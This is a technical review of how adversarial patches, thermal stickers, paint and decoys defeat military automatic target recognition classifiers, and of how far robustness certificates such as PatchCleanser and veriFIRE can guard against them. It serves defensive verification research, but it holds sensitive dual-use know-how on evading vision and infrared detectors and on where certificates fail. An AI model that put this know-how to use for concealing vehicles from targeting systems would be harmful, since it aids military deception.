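More recent patterns can be reused across people and scenes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) tested one pattern of cold patches on five infrared datasets and nine pedestrian detectors, and reported a success rate of 92.59% in physical experiments. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), thermal clothing stops working when the person is so far away that the pattern blurs, or when something covers much of the pattern.

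*Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) reports the thermal result closest to a test on a military vehicle. The researchers put thermal stickers on two full-size Mercedes-Benz cars and filmed them from several angles and distances in different scenes. A detector called Faster R-CNN missed the cars with optimised stickers but found both the plain car and a car with randomly shaped stickers, so the effect didn't come only from covering the surface. Against six detectors not used to design the stickers, the attack's success rates ranged from 73.35% to 95.80%.

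Some attacks target visible-light and infrared cameras at once. Dark and light surfaces absorb different amounts of sunlight, so a colour pattern can also create a temperature pattern. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses this effect, and in its physical tests visible and infrared detectors kept missing the patched vehicle as the angle and distance changed. Comparing images from the two cameras would therefore not protect an ATR system from every patch, although the temperature pattern presumably depends on the weather.

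Results for pedestrians are weak evidence about tanks. *MEC-Patch* (2026) notes that one method built around human heat signatures has limited effect on vehicles. Results for civilian cars are more relevant, but a tank has a larger engine, a hot exhaust and thick armour that warms and cools slowly. Its thermal image can change a lot between a cold start and an hour of driving, and a pattern that works in one state may fail in the other. Military sensors may also view it from much farther away. The pattern's effect then depends on how many pixels it fills, so a powerful lens can make up for some of the distance.

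### Proofs from partial images

A patch certificate covers every image that differs from the original only inside one small region. If 𝓡 is the set of places where the patch could be, *y* the true class and *g* the defended classifier, the specification is

for all R in 𝓡, and all x′ equal to x outside R: g(x′) = y

The opponent may put anything inside R. The certificate requires the classifier to predict the true class, so a misclassified image cannot receive it, whereas the norm-ball certificate described earlier can hold for a wrong answer.

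Chiang and colleagues produced the first such certificates by propagating intervals through the network. Their method took a great deal of computation to train and worked only for small networks and low-resolution images. Later methods instead run an ordinary classifier on incomplete copies of the image, some of which cannot contain the patch.

Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote. In one version, each piece is a vertical band, and the rest of the image is blank. If the image is 32 pixels wide and a 4-pixel-wide band starts at every column, wrapping round at the edge, there are 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the bands. The other 24 contain none of the patch, so their votes cannot change.

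More generally, a patch of width *p* can change at most p + b − 1 votes if the bands have width *b*. Each changed vote can take one vote from the leading class and give it to the runner-up. The leading class is therefore certain to win if

n_A − n_B > 2(p + b − 1)

where n_A and n_B are the votes for the two classes. In the example the lead must be more than 16, so a vote of 26 to 6 gives a certificate and a vote of 22 to 10 does not. The method is "derandomized" because it uses every band instead of a random sample. Its certificates are therefore certain, whereas those of Cohen and colleagues carry a small chance of error.

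The weakness is that the classifier never sees more than an eighth of the image at a time. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, take the opposite approach and hide only a small part. They choose a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. The defended classifier then works as follows:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify every masked copy. If all copies receive the same class, return it.
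2. Otherwise, take each copy whose class differs from the most common one, and apply every mask to it as a second mask.
3. If all the doubly masked versions of a copy keep that copy's class, return it.
4. If no copy passes this test, return the most common class from step 1.

The masks need not start at every pixel. If neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart and the patch is *p* pixels wide, masks of width *p* + *s* − 1 ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, a grid of 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels is enough.

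To certify a test image, the evaluator checks that the network gives the true class for the unpatched image under every mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 36 + 630 = 666 classifications. If they are all correct and an opponent then adds a patch, one mask covers the whole patch. The resulting copy is identical to the original image under the same mask, so the network gives it the true class. The copies therefore cannot all agree on a wrong class in step 1.

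A wrong class cannot pass step 3 either, because one of the second masks covers the patch, and the classifier then returns the true class, which breaks the agreement. Step 4 could return a wrong class only if the true class had failed step 3. This cannot happen, because once the first mask covers the patch, every doubly masked version is free of it and receives the true class. The defended classifier must therefore return the true class.

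As with randomized smoothing, an army could apply this method to a sealed ATR program, provided it can feed the program masked images and use the whole four-step procedure in operation.

To certify an image, the evaluator needs an unpatched version and its true class. An image chip collected in the field may already contain a patch, and nobody has the clean version. Xiang and colleagues say that they do not guarantee robustness for individual images in deployment, and that certified accuracy on a test set only estimates robustness there. *MRCert* (2026) tries to address this by certifying samples that may already contain a patch.

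### How many images the patch certificates cover

The methods perform very differently on ImageNet photographs, as the next table shows for a square patch that covers 2% of the image and can be anywhere. PatchGuard, a method from 2021, limits the area of the image that can affect each part of the network.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
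| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask (claimed) | 84.5% | 75.5% |

PatchCleanser's ordinary accuracy is within one percentage point of the undefended network's 84.8%. Making a network robust to small changes across the whole image usually lowers accuracy much more. But in 2021 PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image, 40 times as long as the undefended network. Derandomized smoothing took 4,740 milliseconds.

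Xiang and colleagues also compared the guarantee with real attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One patch attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 1.7%, and a stronger version reduced it to zero. PatchCleanser was accurate on 77.2% of the images under the weaker attack and 69.9% under the stronger one. Its certified accuracy on these images, a lower bound on its accuracy against any patch of the permitted size, was 63.6%.

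The highest figure in the table needs caution. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly *k* of them cover any patch. If the masked copies are classified differently and one class appears exactly *k* times, the method returns that class. Suppose *k* is six and the vehicle is a tank. The six copies with the patch covered are classified as "tank", but the opponent can influence the results for all the others. If exactly six of those were classified as "truck" and the rest as "tank", the method would return "truck". A proof has to exclude this case, and the published rule does not appear to.

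That objection is inferred from the description of the rule and has not been demonstrated with an attack. Still, the 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports, an older defence, reached with the same masks as PatchCleanser. Minority Reports only raises an alarm when masked copies disagree, which is easier to guarantee because the defence does not have to work out which copy is right. For ATR, an alarm may be enough if a human can look at the image, but an opponent could deliberately trigger alarms to overload the operators.

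Other researchers disagree on which method is currently best. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to images with several labels, calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for images with one label. *MRCert* uses two newer methods, PatchCURE and CrossCert, as its strongest baselines.

Fewer images can be certified against larger patches. With the same number of masks, PatchCleanser certified 66.4% of ImageNet photographs against a 1% patch, 59.0% against 3%, 46.1% against 8% and 20.5% against 25%. The developer has to set the patch size in advance. If the actual patch is larger, no mask fully covers it at some positions, and the proof no longer applies. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that PatchGuard has no robustness against patches even slightly larger than assumed. Overestimating the size is safer, and Xiang and colleagues found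 that it hardly affects ordinary accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

None of these certificates helps if the detector has already missed the vehicle. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first general framework for proving that a detector will still find an object even when an opponent uses a patch to try to hide it. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to know the patch's size and shape in advance by running an ordinary detector on masked versions of the image. These proofs address the kind of attack Du and colleagues carried out. They guarantee that the system finds certain objects, but not that a later classifier names them correctly. Misclassification is a particular risk if the patch shifts the detector's rectangle, because that changes the chip the classifier receives.

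### A 2% patch and a painted vehicle

Suppose a vehicle fills a rectangle of 81 × 40 pixels, or 20%, of a 128 × 128 pixel camera chip. The developer expects a patch covering 2% of the chip, about 18 × 18 pixels. With a grid of 36 masks, PatchCleanser's formulas give masks of 36 × 36 pixels. If the opponent paints the whole vehicle, no single mask can cover the paint, and the patch certificate does not apply.

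| | Assumed patch | Painted vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Size in pixels | 18 × 18 | 81 × 40 |
| Share of the chip | 2% | 20% |
| Altered area still visible under the best single mask | 0% | 67% |
| Altered area still visible under the best pair of masks | 0% | 37% |

The last two figures assume that the vehicle is in the centre of the chip. Every masked copy still shows at least a third of the paint, so the opponent can influence every copy and the proof fails at its first step. The classifier may still recognise the vehicle, but the certificate no longer gives any reason to expect that.

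PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of photographs against an 8% patch and 20.5% against a 25% patch. Those figures are a poor guide to the rate at 20% here, because the 20% is the entire vehicle, whereas a patch that covers a quarter of a typical photograph usually leaves much of the object visible.

The developer could choose masks large enough to cover the painted area wherever it is. The same formulas give a mask size of 88 × 54 pixels, or 29% of the chip. One of these masks hides the whole vehicle, so the classifier must identify it from the surrounding ground. Shaya's network did this correctly for most radar chips, so a high certified accuracy with such masks would be a warning sign that the classifier relies on the background.

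A specification that lets the opponent change every pixel of the vehicle in any way is too demanding, and better masks or networks cannot fix that. The permitted images include an exact picture of a different vehicle on the same ground, so the classifier would have to call a real truck a tank. Real paint is more limited because it leaves the shape of the hull and the shadow unchanged. A useful proof about paint would have to take those limits into account.

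A single small panel is a much better match. The most effective patch in the simulations by Adhikari and colleagues covered 4% of the rectangle around the aircraft. If that rectangle filled 40% of a chip, the patch would cover 1.6% of it, within the assumed 2%. But this percentage depends on how the software cuts the chip, because a wider chip makes the patch a smaller share of the image while just as much of the vehicle stays covered.

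Small targets are harder to certify even when the patch stays within the limit. In the example, two of the 36 × 36 masks can hide 63% of the vehicle, and the classifier must still identify it correctly for the image to be certified. A single mask could completely cover a vehicle that fills only 5% of a chip. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally lower for photographs with small objects.

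Certified accuracy also depends on what the masks hide. Some ImageNet classes, such as hamsters, reached 100% certified accuracy, while others reached only 4%, including the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed that resembles several others. The effect is extreme when a small detail defines the class, as on a speed-limit sign. For such images, training the network on masked examples makes a large difference, as the next table shows for ResNet-type networks. The traffic-sign figures come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) and the others from Xiang and colleagues.

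| Test images | Patch size | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, training with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, 102 kinds | 2% | 61.0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.4% | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| House numbers | 2.4% | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| Traffic signs | 2.4% | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The ordinarily trained network for house numbers classified 96.6% of the unaltered images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 0.9%, which a developer could not have guessed from a normal test. On traffic signs under a real digital patch attack, adding PatchCleanser to an ordinarily trained classifier lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6%. With PatchCleanser and training with masks, accuracy was 85.7%.

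Military targets are probably more like traffic signs than hamsters, in that hiding a small part of one can make its class hard to identify. The BTR-60 and BTR-70, for example, are similar eight-wheeled carriers, and a mask may hide the few features that distinguish them. A certificate for the broader class "armoured personnel carrier" would be easier to obtain and might be enough for some decisions.

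The opponent may also use several patches. Du and colleagues laid separate strips around the car, which violates the assumption of one patch. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by treating each pair of masks as a single mask, but the evaluator must then check combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, this raises the number of classifications per image from 666 to 66,711, and three patches require about 2.4 million. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one 2% patch and 45.8% for two 1% patches, although the total area was the same. Allowing any rectangle of up to 1%, instead of only a square, reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

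All these proofs assume that pixels outside the patch stay exactly the same. Paint on a panel nearly meets that condition if the camera's settings are fixed. Heat often does not, because it spreads into the surrounding metal. A hot or cold patch can also make the camera adjust its gain, which changes every other pixel in the frame. Masking the patch does not remove these other changes. To use a patch certificate with a thermal camera, a developer would have to fix the gain or prove that the classifier also tolerates small changes across the rest of the chip.

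## Decoys, concealment and answers that ought to change

Certificates against reflectors and patches are meant to guarantee that a correct answer stays the same. With a decoy, the sensor accurately records a dummy rather than an altered view of a tank. If the classifier calls the dummy a tank, it is wrong about the unaltered image, and a certificate for that image proves that small changes to it will not correct the error.

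### A dummy, a net and an unknown vehicle

The table shows which image a norm-ball certificate would surround in three cases, and what it would prove.

| Object | Image at the centre of the ball | What the certificate proves | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy that the classifier calls a tank | The dummy | The answer stays "tank" | Not a target |
| Tank under a net that the detector misses | None | Nothing | Tank |
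| Vehicle of a type absent from training | The unknown vehicle | The answer stays whichever known class the classifier chose | Unknown |

The dummy's certificate may well have a large radius. A good dummy reproduces the features the classifier uses to recognise tanks, and an image with strong tank features usually lies far from the boundary with other classes. Certified accuracy would count the answer "tank" as an error only if the test set contained correctly labelled dummies, and the usual ten-class MSTAR test contains none.

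A valid certificate for a test chip of a tank in the open does not apply to the same tank under the net. If a cover blocks everything the sensor could record from beneath it, a covered tank and a covered frame of the same shape produce the same image, and no classifier can label both correctly.

The third case arises because most classifiers have a fixed list of classes. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) point out in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing ATR algorithms assume the same classes in training and in use. A network with ten outputs and no reject option has to assign an eleventh kind of vehicle to one of its ten classes, and it may do so with a wide margin.

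Suppose a simple classifier separates trucks from tanks by the average brightness of the vehicle. Trucks average 0.4, tanks average 0.6, and the boundary is at 0.5, so a typical tank's brightness can change by 0.1 before the answer changes. A missile launcher with a brightness of 0.8 resembles nothing in the training set, but the classifier wrongly labels it a tank, with a margin of 0.3, three times that of a typical tank.

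Stability alone is easy to achieve, because a classifier can give the same answer to every input. According to *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017), no other kind of classifier can have a guaranteed minimum robustness radius at every possible input.

### When the true class changes inside the ball

A certificate can also prove an error when the classifier is right about the original image, if the ball is large enough to include an image of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the theory. Let O(x) be the class that people assign to an image. An invariance adversarial example is an image x* for which

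‖x* − x‖ ≤ r,  f(x*) = f(x),  O(x*) ≠ O(x)

People see a different class, but the classifier's answer stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns *x* into an image of another class. If the certified radius is below ε*(x), the ball around *x* contains no image of another class. If the radius is larger, the ball contains at least one image that should get a different label, and the certificate proves that the classifier gives it the same label as *x*.

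Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, the only image task on which networks had become robust to large changes. One network provably classified at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. A change of that size can turn a black pixel 0.4 grey and a white one 0.6 grey, enough to fade one pen stroke and sketch in another.

For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label.

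| | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| Certified network agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

The network kept the original label on 96% of the images the program altered. A network that never changed its answer would score both figures in the last row. (The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.) The proof of 87% was mathematically correct, but it counted the old label as the right answer for every image in the ball.

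Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. When the program's changes made people read a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to resist small changes agreed 8% to 27% of the time.

An L∞ radius of 0.4 is far larger than any at which verifiers have proved robustness for photographs or vehicles. At the radii of 0.0001 to 0.01 in the Boeing study, an image of one vehicle is unlikely to turn into an image of another. This would become more likely if developers enlarged the ball until it covered the changes that reflectors or paint make to an image.

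The theory also does not quite fit decoys, because it assumes that people can tell the true class from the image. A good enough dummy looks like a tank to people as well, so O(x) is "tank" and the classifier is counted as correct when it answers "tank". That answer is still wrong because the object is a dummy, which the image may not show.

The opposite mistake can also occur in verification, when a verifier reports a counterexample in which the classifier was right to change its answer. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined 695 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for one handwritten-digit network. A panel of other networks accepted the new label in 48 of them (6.9%). A manual check raised the number to 79, or 11.4% (the paper's text gives 12.86%). For a network that classifies small colour photographs, the manual check found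 35 such cases among 615 counterexamples. Likewise, a failed proof for a BTR-60 may mean only that a slightly altered image chip looks like a BTR-70.

### How far apart the vehicle classes are

Two images of different classes can't both have correct certificates of radius r if they are less than 2r apart. The image halfway between them would be within r of both, and the classifier can give it only one label.

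In an invented example, a BTR-60 and a BTR-70 are imaged on the same spot from the same angle, and their closest pair of chips differs in 25 pixels by 0.4 each. The L2 distance between the two chips is 0.4 × √25 = 2.0.

| Certified L2 radius | What the ball around the BTR-60 chip contains | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Neither the halfway image nor the BTR-70 chip | Both chips can have correct certificates |
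| 1.2 | The halfway image | Only one chip can have a correct certificate |
| 2.87 | The BTR-70 chip itself | A correct certificate for the BTR-60 proves that the classifier gets the BTR-70 wrong |

The radius in the last row is the average size of the change that one simulated reflector caused in the study by Peng and colleagues. In this example, an L2 ball large enough to include a change of that size would also contain the other carrier.

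*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the main argument that such conflicts are avoidable. It proves that if images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust at radius *r*. That classifier picks the class with the nearest example. An image moved by less than *r* is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

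They then measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes.

| Images | Radius commonly tested | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

The house-number figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy examples. In every row the commonly tested radius is less than half the distance, so Yang and colleagues conclude that robust networks usually lose accuracy because of current training methods, and that this loss is not inevitable. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets the test radius at half the smallest distance.

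The experiment with altered digits shows why that rule can allow too large a change. The digits in the training set are at least 0.737 apart, but people read many of them differently after a change of only 0.4. A dataset contains only some of the images that could exist, so its nearest image of another class may be much farther from x than ε*(x).

A limited search in 2026 found no published figure for the smallest pixel distance between MSTAR classes. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) says that different classes are very similar in the radar images, but gives no distance. The closest work is *Class separability assessments and MSE algorithm robustness* (Worrell, Parker and Bryant, 1997), which studied how well mean squared error separates vehicle classes. It cites earlier research that found large differences between variants within some classes. Mean squared error can be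 converted to the L2 distance used here by taking its square root and, for 128 × 128 chips, multiplying by 128.

A measured distance could also be misleading. On a 30 dB scale, speckle alone typically puts two chips about 34 apart, so the half-distance rule might allow an L2 radius of around 17. But a BTR-70 parked exactly where the BTR-60 stood would have the same speckle around it, and in the example its chip would be only 2.0 away from the BTR-60's.

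The L∞ norm does no better. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) notes that the largest pixel difference between two images is nearly always close to 1. In a radar chip, moving one bright scatterer is enough to produce such a difference. Half of that is about 0.5, and an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any chip contains a uniform grey image with no vehicle.

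Two images of the same vehicle can also be further apart in pixel distance than images of two different vehicles, which *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls misalignment. *Automatic Target Recognition Using Discrimination Based on Optimal Transport* (2019) uses radar images of parked sedans, SUVs and vans to compare L2, a pixel distance, with a distance that measures how much brightness has to move and how far. Moving a bright spot by one pixel is a small change under the second distance.

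No distance is likely to remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance and one example of each class, every image could be classified correctly by finding the nearest example. They conclude that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

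### The certificate surrounds the image that arrives

The lack of a clean image in the field affects norm-ball certificates as well as patch certificates. A deployed system can certify only the region around the image it receives, and an opponent may already have altered that image.

Such a certificate still rules out small changes as the cause of a wrong answer. Suppose the observed image x′ has a certified radius *r*, and an opponent produced it by changing a clean image *x* by less than *r*. Then *x* lies inside the ball around x′, so the classifier would have given it the same answer, though that answer may be wrong. If the change was larger than *r*, as with most reflectors and patches, the certificate guarantees nothing about the classifier's answer for *x*.

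*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit this. Its Shadow Attack makes large but smooth changes in brightness, which look natural to people, and searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong but that still receives a strong certificate. Against randomized smoothing, this means finding an image whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same wrong class. The table compares the average certified L2 radii of ordinary images and attack images.

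| Photographs | Noise | Ordinary images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger certified radii than ordinary images at every noise level. The paper claims the same for ImageNet, but its figures show clearly smaller radii for the wrong answers at the two higher noise levels. The researchers tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image to save computing time, which may have weakened the attack.

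They also attacked networks that use bound propagation. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, these networks gave a correct, certified answer on about 28% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The attack produced a wrong, certified answer on about 33%. The success rate at a radius of 2/255 is uncertain, because the paper's table implies nearly 50% but its text gives about 15%.

These certificates were all valid, because the attack images lay outside the certified balls around the original photographs and had certified balls of their own. Ghiasi and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct. They had full access to the networks and edited the pixels directly, so the experiment does not show that an object in a scene could have the same effect on an ATR system. A decoy maker may not need to search for such edits, since a convincing dummy could receive a large certificate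 by resembling a tank.

Later work has mostly strengthened the warning. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used certificates to guide an attack, because an attacker can work out from each one how far the next step must go. The median change their attack needed was more than 10% smaller than for comparable attacks. They recommend keeping certificates secret. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) goes further and uses the mathematics of smoothing to guarantee that the classifier keeps misclassifying altered images.

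Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate does not inherently indicate whether someone has attacked an image. They allow that attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, since such images often lie near a class boundary, but call this a rule of thumb without theoretical support. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal for an operator. The CIFAR-10 results above contradict the rule of thumb, while two of the three ImageNet results agree with it.

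They also consider the objection that a partial guarantee is better than none, and reply that users may mistake it for full protection and neglect other defences. That risk is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, but it does not make the guarantee worthless, because the guarantee still holds when an opponent can make only small changes.

### What recent decoys imitate

The war in Ukraine has increased demand for dummy vehicles. These cheap decoys are meant to deceive the enemy so that an army loses fewer real tanks and rocket launchers, according to Reuters' *Czech company sees boom in market for fake tanks, HIMARS* (2023). The Czech company, Inflatech, made more than 30 types at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inflatable tanks and missiles* (2023), and its chief executive would not say whether Ukraine used them. Euromaidan Press, summarising a *Forbes* article,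 reports that Inflatech supplied Ukraine with inflatable Leopard 2A4 tanks.

Some of these decoys imitate more than shape. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Inflatech uses hot air to reproduce a vehicle's infrared signature, and flexible reflectors and reflective film to deceive radar. Another maker's decoys contain a heat source, according to Forces News, which says the heat makes them resemble the real thing on radar, although radar does not record heat. Simpler decoys include a Turkish company's inflatable armoured vehicles, which have a low thermal and radar signature, according to Janes' *TDU Defense Systems presents Kirpi armoured vehicle decoy* (2023).

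Some evidence suggests that decoys deceive people. Euromaidan Press reports that a Russian Lancet attack drone destroyed a dummy Leopard in the Donetsk region in 2024. A representative of the Turkish company told Janes that ground fire had hit some of its decoys. The manufacturer Inflatech claims that its decoys look real to an RQ-20, a small reconnaissance drone, from about 1,500 metres.

These reports provide little evidence about classifiers, because a strike on a dummy is evidence about recognition software only if software chose the target. People and networks also rely on different features. A drone operator might notice a sagging gun barrel that a network ignores, while a radar classifier might reject a dummy whose reflectors are in the wrong places. To measure the risk to an ATR system, a tester would have to record decoys with the system's own sensor and count how often the classifier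 labels them as targets.

### Rejection, repeated looks and other sensors

A developer could answer that a complete ATR system does not have to rely on one label from one image. It can reject unfamiliar objects, take another image or use data from another sensor.

Rejection has the most experimental support, at least for unknown vehicles. Researchers call the task open-set recognition. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists several earlier methods for MSTAR, some of which score how well a chip fits the known classes and compare that score with a threshold. Safaei and colleagues' method outperformed many other open-set methods on DSIAC, a collection of vehicle images.

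The design of these tests limits what they show about decoys. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) treats six MSTAR classes as known and the other four as unknown. Those four are real vehicles that were not designed to resemble the other six. A decoy maker tries to match a known class, and the closer the match, the less reason such a score gives to reject the decoy. A stricter threshold would catch more decoys but also reject more real tanks that are muddy, damaged or partly hidden.

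Some certified networks have a built-in reject option. Cullen and colleagues describe a global form of robustness, in which any two images within a set distance of each other must receive the same answer unless the network abstains on one of them. This creates a band between the classes where the network abstains. An ambiguous vehicle near a boundary would fall in that band, but a convincing dummy would not, because it lies well inside the "tank" region.

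Repeated looks help when the errors are independent. Suppose a classifier calls a type of dummy a tank 30% of the time. With independent errors, it would make that mistake on three looks in a row 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. But if 30% of the dummies fool it every time and the rest never do, the error rate after three looks is still 30%. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, because a new angle or a shorter distance can reveal details that weren't visible at first. Euromaidan Press describes Ukrainian drone footage of apparent T-72s that turned out on closer inspection to be inflatable. This supports taking a closer look, although the example involves people watching video rather than a classifier. Decoy crews can respond by moving their dummies, which Forces News says makes them more realistic.

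A second sensor should work well against a decoy that copies only shape. The Turkish decoys have weak heat and radar signatures, so they might fool a visible-light camera but not a thermal camera or radar. Inflatech's decoys are meant to fool all three. The company's description does not show that they do, but if they do, a system that only counts how many sensors report "tank" could become more confident in the wrong answer.

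Developers can also add decoys to the training set as a separate class. A certificate could then prove that the classifier still correctly labels a known dummy "decoy" under small changes to the image. The distance between classes still limits the radius. If the closest images of the dummy and the tank are 2.0 apart, both can have correct certificates only up to a radius of 1.0. A better dummy at a distance of 0.5 would reduce that limit to 0.25. An opponent could also cover a real tank so that it resembles a known decoy, and the classifier's wrong answer of "decoy" could then be certified.

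## Certificates stated over physical quantities

A norm-ball certificate treats every pixel as a separate quantity that an opponent may change. The alternative is to describe the change with a few physical numbers, such as a target's intensity or a camera's position, and to prove the answer for every value of those numbers. If G is a model that turns the parameters *p* into an image, P is their permitted range and *y* is the right class, the specification is

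for all p in P: f(G(p)) = y

The specification covers images that may differ greatly from each other, as long as G can produce them. It leaves out small pixel changes that no physical cause would produce. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) verifies networks against haze, blur and contrast changes, which are common in use but typically not small in the usual norms.

The specification for added radar scatterers also has this form. The studies that presented those attacks did not try to prove it, but researchers have proved specifications of this form for simpler changes.

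### Turning a physical change into an input

Most verifiers accept only a network and a range for each of its inputs. The usual solution is to build G as extra layers in front of the classifier. The simplest case is a target whose intensity varies against a fixed background. With background *b*, target pattern *t* and intensity *s*, the image is

L(s) = b + s·t

The verifier then checks the combined network f(L(s)), whose only input is *s*. Existing verifiers can handle this network because L is a linear layer with weights *t* and bias *b*.

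Suppose the image has two pixels, with b = (0.2, 0.2) and t = (0.3, 0.1), and one neuron in the classifier's first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.1). Substituting x₁ = 0.2 + 0.3s and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1s gives ReLU(0.1s − 0.1), which switches on when *s* passes 1. Every ReLU in the first layer becomes a function of *s* with at most one switching point. Between the switching points of all the network's ReLUs, the output is a straight-line function of *s*, so it is easy to check.

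A norm ball cannot express the same requirement. Raising the target's intensity from 1 to 2 adds *t* to the image and removing the target subtracts *t*, so both changes have the same size in any norm. In the example, the original image (0.5, 0.3) has an L∞ distance of 0.3 from both the doubled target (0.8, 0.4) and the empty scene (0.2, 0.2). Any ball around the original that includes the stronger target therefore also includes the empty scene, and a certificate for that ball would prove that the classifier reports a target in the empty scene.

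### The veriFIRE study

Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) applied this construction to an airborne infrared wildfire detector in *veriFIRE*, a project run jointly by the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. An earlier paper, also called *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022), reported that potential clients had limited interest in ordinary local robustness. They wanted to know, for example, that a system that detects a small fire will also detect a stronger one in the same scene.

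The system works much like an ATR chain. One network searches the infrared video for suspicious spots, and another gives each spot a score. The scoring network receives two 25 × 25 pixel crops, one from an earlier frame and one from the current frame. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers verified only the scoring network, which has 92,481 parameters. They took 2,011 backgrounds from recorded flights and added simulated fires to the current frame, as the developers do in training.

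The paper describes the networks as already deployed in the operational system, which would make this a rare published proof about a network in service. But it also says that Elbit is still considering the system for use on aerial vehicles, so the system's exact status is unclear.

The researchers first checked that the score never falls below its starting value when the fire grows up to twice as strong:

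for all s from 1 to 2: f(L(s)) ≥ f(L(1))

They then checked that the system still detects the fire under every permitted amount of sensor blur. The verifier in both cases was α,β-CROWN.

| Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score does not fall below its starting value | 1,134 (56.39%) | 877 (43.61%) | 0 |
| Detection under sensor blur | 548 (27.3%) | 212 (10.5%) | 1,251 (62.2%) |

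The 877 counterexamples on intensity are not necessarily missed fires, because a drop in score from 0.99 to 0.98 violates the property even if both scores are above the threshold. The paper does not report how far the scores fell or how often they crossed the threshold, so the practical importance of the 43.61% is unknown. Rounding could also account for a few of the counterexamples, because the two scores are equal at s = 1 and the proof has no margin for error there.

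The 1,134 proofs guarantee detection of the stronger fire only if the system detected the original one. They also allow the score to rise and then partly fall again, because the property compares each score only with the score at s = 1. The 2022 definition is stricter because it compares every pair of intensities.

Each intensity query took less than five minutes on one processor. With a single input, trying a thousand values of *s* would probably have found most of the counterexamples faster than the verifier's average of 212 seconds. The proofs are more valuable because they also cover every value between those a tester might try.

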